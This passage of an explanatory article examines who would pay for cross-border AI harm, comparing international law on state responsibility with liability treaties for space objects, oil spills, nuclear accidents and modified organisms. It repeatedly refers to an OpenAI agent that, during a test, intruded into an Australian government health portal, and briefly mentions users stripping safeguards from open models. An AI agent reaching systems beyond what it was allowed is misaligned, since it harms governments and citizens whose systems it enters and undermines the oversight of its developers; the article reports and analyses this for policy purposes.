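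The articles refer to unlikely disasters, which suits frontier AI, but they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". Harm from an engineered virus that crossed a border would qualify, while harm from copying government files probably would not. Lawyers could dispute whether a frozen payment system would qualify.

In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should bear the loss. Under them, governments should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and carry insurance or other financial security, and the government should find more money if that runs out. Foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones. But the principles are not binding, and they define the operator as whoever controls the activity when the incident occurs. OpenAI controlled its agent in that sense, but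 a developer that published a model's weights two years before an incident has a good argument that it no longer controlled the activity.

A state is not responsible for a private company's conduct just because the company is based there. Under the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility, Australia could attribute the intrusion to the United States if, for example, OpenAI had acted on the US government's instructions or under its control, but there is no sign that it did.

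Australia would therefore have to argue that the American government itself had failed to regulate. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which said that a state can be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence over private emitters. By analogy, Australia could point to the lack of a federal law on isolating dangerous AI tests. But Australia's own published position on cyberspace is that a state should act once it is aware of wrongdoing from its territory, and even OpenAI didn't know about the June intrusion until August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has also called the intrusion's direct implications minor, which makes "significant harm" hard to claim. The United States would have a weaker excuse for an intrusion after the Hugging Face attack became public in July.

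Even a strong claim might never reach a judge. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia could sue there only with US consent or under a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction. Otherwise, Australia would have to negotiate.

### Four kinds of treaty

States have agreed in advance who pays for harm from some dangerous activities. The dollar figures below are approximate because the oil treaties use an international unit of account.

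| Treaties | Who pays | Standard | Limit | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space objects (1972) | The launching state | Strict, for damage on the ground | None | None |
| Oil spills from tankers (1992 and 2003) | The shipowner, then companies that receive oil | Strict | About $125 million for the largest ships; about $1 billion with both funds | Levies on oil received by sea |
| Nuclear accidents (Paris and Brussels conventions, as revised in 2004) | The plant's operator, then governments | Strict | At least €700 million from the operator; €1.5 billion in total | Public money from the plant's host state, then from all members |
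| Modified organisms (Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur, 2010) | The operator, as national law defines it | Left to national law | Left to national law | None |

The Space Liability Convention avoids the attribution problem by making a state liable for damage caused by a private rocket if the state launched it, arranged the launch or provided the territory or facility for it. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Although the convention sets no limit on liability, Canada received only about half of what it claimed, and no larger case has tested the convention.

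The oil treaties are better designed for victims than the nuclear ones, because they let victims sue in their own country and generally require other members to enforce the judgment. The nuclear treaties send most claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI treaty modeled on the nuclear treaties could therefore require the Sydney families to sue in California, while one modeled on the oil treaties would let them sue at home and collect in California.

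The nuclear and oil treaties also treat harm caused by criminals differently. A nuclear operator must pay even if terrorists cause the accident, but not if war does. A shipowner can escape liability if a saboteur caused the whole spill, but the oil fund still pays. The oil approach would suit the misuse of an AI model that a developer had guarded carefully, because victims would get compensation without the developer paying all of it.

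The treaty on modified organisms offers victims the least. It requires governments to make operators respond to damage to biodiversity, for example by containing it, and leaves ordinary compensation claims to national law. Its definition of "operator" is useful, though, because national law can extend it to the organism's developer, producer, exporter or carrier, and AI supply chains have a similar mix of companies.

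The funds are too small to cover a catastrophe. If a biological attack killed 2,000 people and each family received $2 million, compensation would total $4 billion. The oil system's limit would cover about a quarter of that, and the nuclear system's would cover less than half.

### Proposals for an AI regime

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* draws on several of these systems and concludes that governing cross-border AI harm will probably require strict liability, pooled compensation, a designated party to claim against, and international risk-sharing. It deliberately doesn't propose an institution, so it doesn't settle who would pay into the pool or how much.

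The most useful part of the paper describes what would go wrong. A nuclear operator is usually a large company that can bear liability, but the firm deploying an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country that built a medical chatbot on an American open model. Victims can sue the start-up but may get little from it, and the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Minimum liability amounts like those in the Paris Convention could also keep countries with little capital or undeveloped insurance markets from joining a treaty.

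The paper also considers the no-fault scheme that international organisations set up for COVID-19 vaccines. The scheme could pay injured people even in countries with weak courts, but the paper doubts that governments should fund the same thing for AI, because taxpayers would cover the losses while companies kept the profits. Governments could instead follow the model of the oil funds and finance an AI fund with a levy on developers' computing power. Taxpayers would then have to contribute only if the money ran out.

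In an earlier paper, *International Cybertorts* (2018), law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for cyber operations that cause significant harm in other countries, even if the operations broke no existing rule of international law. She was mainly concerned with states' own actions. To cover OpenAI's agent, her proposal would need a rule like the space treaty's, with the state where a developer trains or runs a model in place of the launching state.

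The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires its members to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights. It doesn't set up a fund or specify which company or country pays.

### Why would the host states agree?

If the host state had to pay, the United States and China would have the largest bills, and most other countries would be protected at little cost. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects rivalry between the two to make any agreement harder, because neither wants to slow its own companies or trusts the other to disclose accidents. The US government already objects to much milder measures. TimesLIVE reports that it denounced as "censorship" an Australian plan to make technology companies responsible for users' safety. But the United States would also gain something from a reciprocal rule, because it could be a victim too, for example if someone used a Chinese open model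 to attack American hospitals.

Liability is harder to assign when a model's weights are open. Canada could identify Cosmos 954, and an oil tanker has a registered owner, but an attacker might use a model that an American company trained, a French start-up modified and an anonymous user stripped of its safeguards. The space treaty makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable, and an AI treaty could do the same for every country whose companies contributed to the model. Victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used.

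Verification is weak even for closed models. Australia's own systems did not detect the Medicare intrusion, and Albanese wants to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia learned of it from OpenAI. A compensation treaty would depend on similar disclosures from companies that would then have to pay. An agreement on reporting incidents looks more achievable. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

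States accepted the earlier treaties when they had something to gain or had just suffered a disaster. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted British and French beaches. Britain managed to sue the foreign owner by serving papers on a sister ship in Singapore, and Britain and France eventually settled with the owner for £3 million. States adopted the first oil liability treaty in 1969. Shipping nations and oil companies had reason to accept it because it set a uniform rule and limited what they owed.

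The nuclear treaties also offered the industry a limit on its liability and protected equipment suppliers from lawsuits abroad. They bound only the countries that joined. The Soviet Union had not joined when its Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid foreign victims nothing. The space treaty came when few countries could launch anything and governments controlled nearly all launches, so the two superpowers could accept it at a small expected cost.

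The results were worse where the exporting countries had little to gain. Countries that import genetically modified crops wanted strong liability rules but got a weak treaty that the United States has not joined. The Council of Europe's 1993 Lugano Convention would have imposed strict liability for dangerous activities in general, but it never came into force. An AI treaty would probably need to offer host states a cap on liability, which would weaken deterrence for the richest developers.

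Importing countries can set conditions for doing business there without the host states' consent. Members of the oil treaty must require insurance from large tankers that use their ports, even those registered in countries that never joined. Australia could likewise require any developer that wants customers or data centres there to carry insurance, accept the jurisdiction of Australian courts and promise to pay their judgments. It could extend those terms to harm from internal tests, which would cover another intrusion like the one at Medicare. But it would have no such leverage over a developer that publishes its model weights online and does no business in Australia.
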